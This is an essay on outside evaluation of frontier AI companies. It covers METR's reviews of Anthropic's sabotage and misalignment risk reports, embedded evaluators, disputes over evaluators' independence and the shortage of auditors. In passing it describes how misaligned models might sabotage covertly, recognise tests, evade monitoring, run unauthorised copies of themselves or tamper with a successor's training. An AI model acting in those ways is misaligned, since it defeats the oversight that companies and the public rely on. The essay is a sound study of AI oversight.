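Anthropic has also sought outside reviews that its policy did not require. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it shared redacted and unredacted drafts. In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. By August 2026, it described the corresponding risk from its models as low rather than very low.

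### METR's verdict on misalignment

In its August report, Anthropic argued at length that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It based this on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, and that the company would probably stop much of the harm from misalignment that appears only in certain situations. To support the claim about hidden misalignment, Anthropic cited its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it had trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. It also published a review of the assessment by Claude, which is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

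Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, which is more control than its own policy allows in a compulsory review. Anthropic did neither, and METR made small changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions.

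The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This makes their agreement less reassuring than it sounds. If a model can't carry out a complicated sabotage plan unnoticed, it matters less whether it would try. But that protection weakens as models become more capable, and METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The limitations Anthropic listed in the report included the possibilities that models had stronger covert abilities than it believed and that they recognised tests more often.

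Examples that Anthropic included in its internal report but withheld from the public also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since an account of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. But outsiders who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, and they had no way to discover this.

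METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research but found that the report's evidence did not establish it. In both cases, a reader who saw only the headline would have learned that an independent group agreed with the company. For anyone who wants to rely on Risk Reports, it matters more that the company twice reached a conclusion its report did not adequately support.

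The problem extends beyond Anthropic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring too.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whatever its rivals did.

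The main argument for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies is that a company can do dangerous things with a model long before releasing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. Other risks depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies accepted the argument.

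METR (2026) came to a related conclusion from its own work, writing in a June progress report that, for misalignment risk, assessing a whole company at regular intervals looked much more promising than assessing one model at a time on release. It said broader analysis and deeper access had allowed it to describe the limits of the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

Anthropic put its version of the plan into effect on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, space in its offices and access to internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, which is a clear improvement on the terms of the misalignment review. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive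 findings.

METR's November assessment of research speed showed how much control that leaves with the company. As Brinsa puts it, METR controlled its methods and conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though it cooperated more than METR expected. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers could at least see that the public evidence was incomplete, which they could not tell from a company report that left evidence out without saying so.

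### A verdict or the evidence?

Cotra (2026), giving her own opinion rather than METR's, thinks companies and evaluators talk too much about verification. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that most of what companies say about losing control of AI is too general for anyone to verify or disprove. Researchers also have no settled way to measure the danger. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists by testing specific hypotheses and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as they can.

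Published evidence would let rival companies copy safety methods that work, which is hard now because system cards and risk reports leave out practical details. It would also involve scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but have less to gain than company staff from moving fast. And it would let people judge the evaluators, since a verdict alone doesn't show whether an investigation was careful or favored the company. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable, and says METR withheld its prompts and code when it reported on the Hugging Face breach.

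Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a different compromise, in which the company gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. This arrangement is sensible for instructions that would help someone build a weapon, but less satisfactory for evidence about whether the company has crossed its own threshold, since outsiders then have to trust the evaluator's judgement as well as the company's.

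### Who appoints and pays the evaluators?

That trust depends partly on who chooses the evaluators and who pays them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What the evaluator can do about a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no cash from the company but uses its models free | Publish it, with any redactions Anthropic requires |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | The developer, from evaluators registered with the government | The developer, whatever the result | Report an imminent danger within 72 hours |
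| Bank supervision | The government | The government employs the supervisors | Use legal powers against the bank |

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) flatly answers no and calls Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors a malicious lie. METR can't punish Anthropic, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

Gyges also doubts that METR is independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR's free use of models is worth a lot of money, even though METR doesn't sell it. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving paid for. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, used to employ Karnofsky, and its main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that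 the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

The objection about power is right, and more access would not answer it. The objection about independence is harder to judge. METR's reviews since then do not seem lenient. It called Anthropic's case on misalignment inadequate, disclosed the redactions and criticised the company's public estimate of its research speed-up. Still, good conduct by the present staff does not remove a conflict of interest, and readers can't see what METR might have written under other arrangements. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with close personal relationships at the company. Letting a third party check whether METR's team meets that rule would take little effort.

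An evaluation can still be sound if the company pays for it, but the arrangement is risky when the company also chooses the evaluator and can replace it. The White House Accord may have this problem, since the companies hire its outside auditors. A government could instead collect a fee from every developer and assign the evaluators itself. Anthropic could do something similar now on a small scale by letting the trust choose the embedded team and decide when its work ends, although the trust is part of the company's governance.

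### Are there enough people to do it?

The shortage that led Anthropic to call outside review an experiment is real. Anthropic employs thousands of people, while METR, according to Gyges, tells the press that it has about 35 employees, many of whom do other work.

If six companies each needed a permanent team for each of four kinds of risk, and every team were the size of the one that assessed Anthropic's research speed (2.5 people), the work would take 60 people. METR could not supply that many, but 60 is tiny compared with the companies' own staffs, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Finding 60 people who understand frontier models and have no ties to the companies will be harder than paying them, because many of the people who understand the models best work at those companies.

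Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, among others. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would let a second team check the first team's results, which matters because few groups can do the work and many of their members know one another.

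The shortage of experienced evaluators is a good reason to check the most dangerous models and the least certain judgements first, but a much weaker reason to let a company choose its own evaluators or decide which findings the public may read. Companies also control the access that new evaluators need to gain experience, so they can ease or worsen the shortage.

More auditors would not help much with promises too vague to check. If a company promises only to use safeguards it considers adequate, even an auditor with complete access can do little more than confirm that its leaders considered them adequate. Companies can write promises that are specific enough to check without waiting for more auditors.
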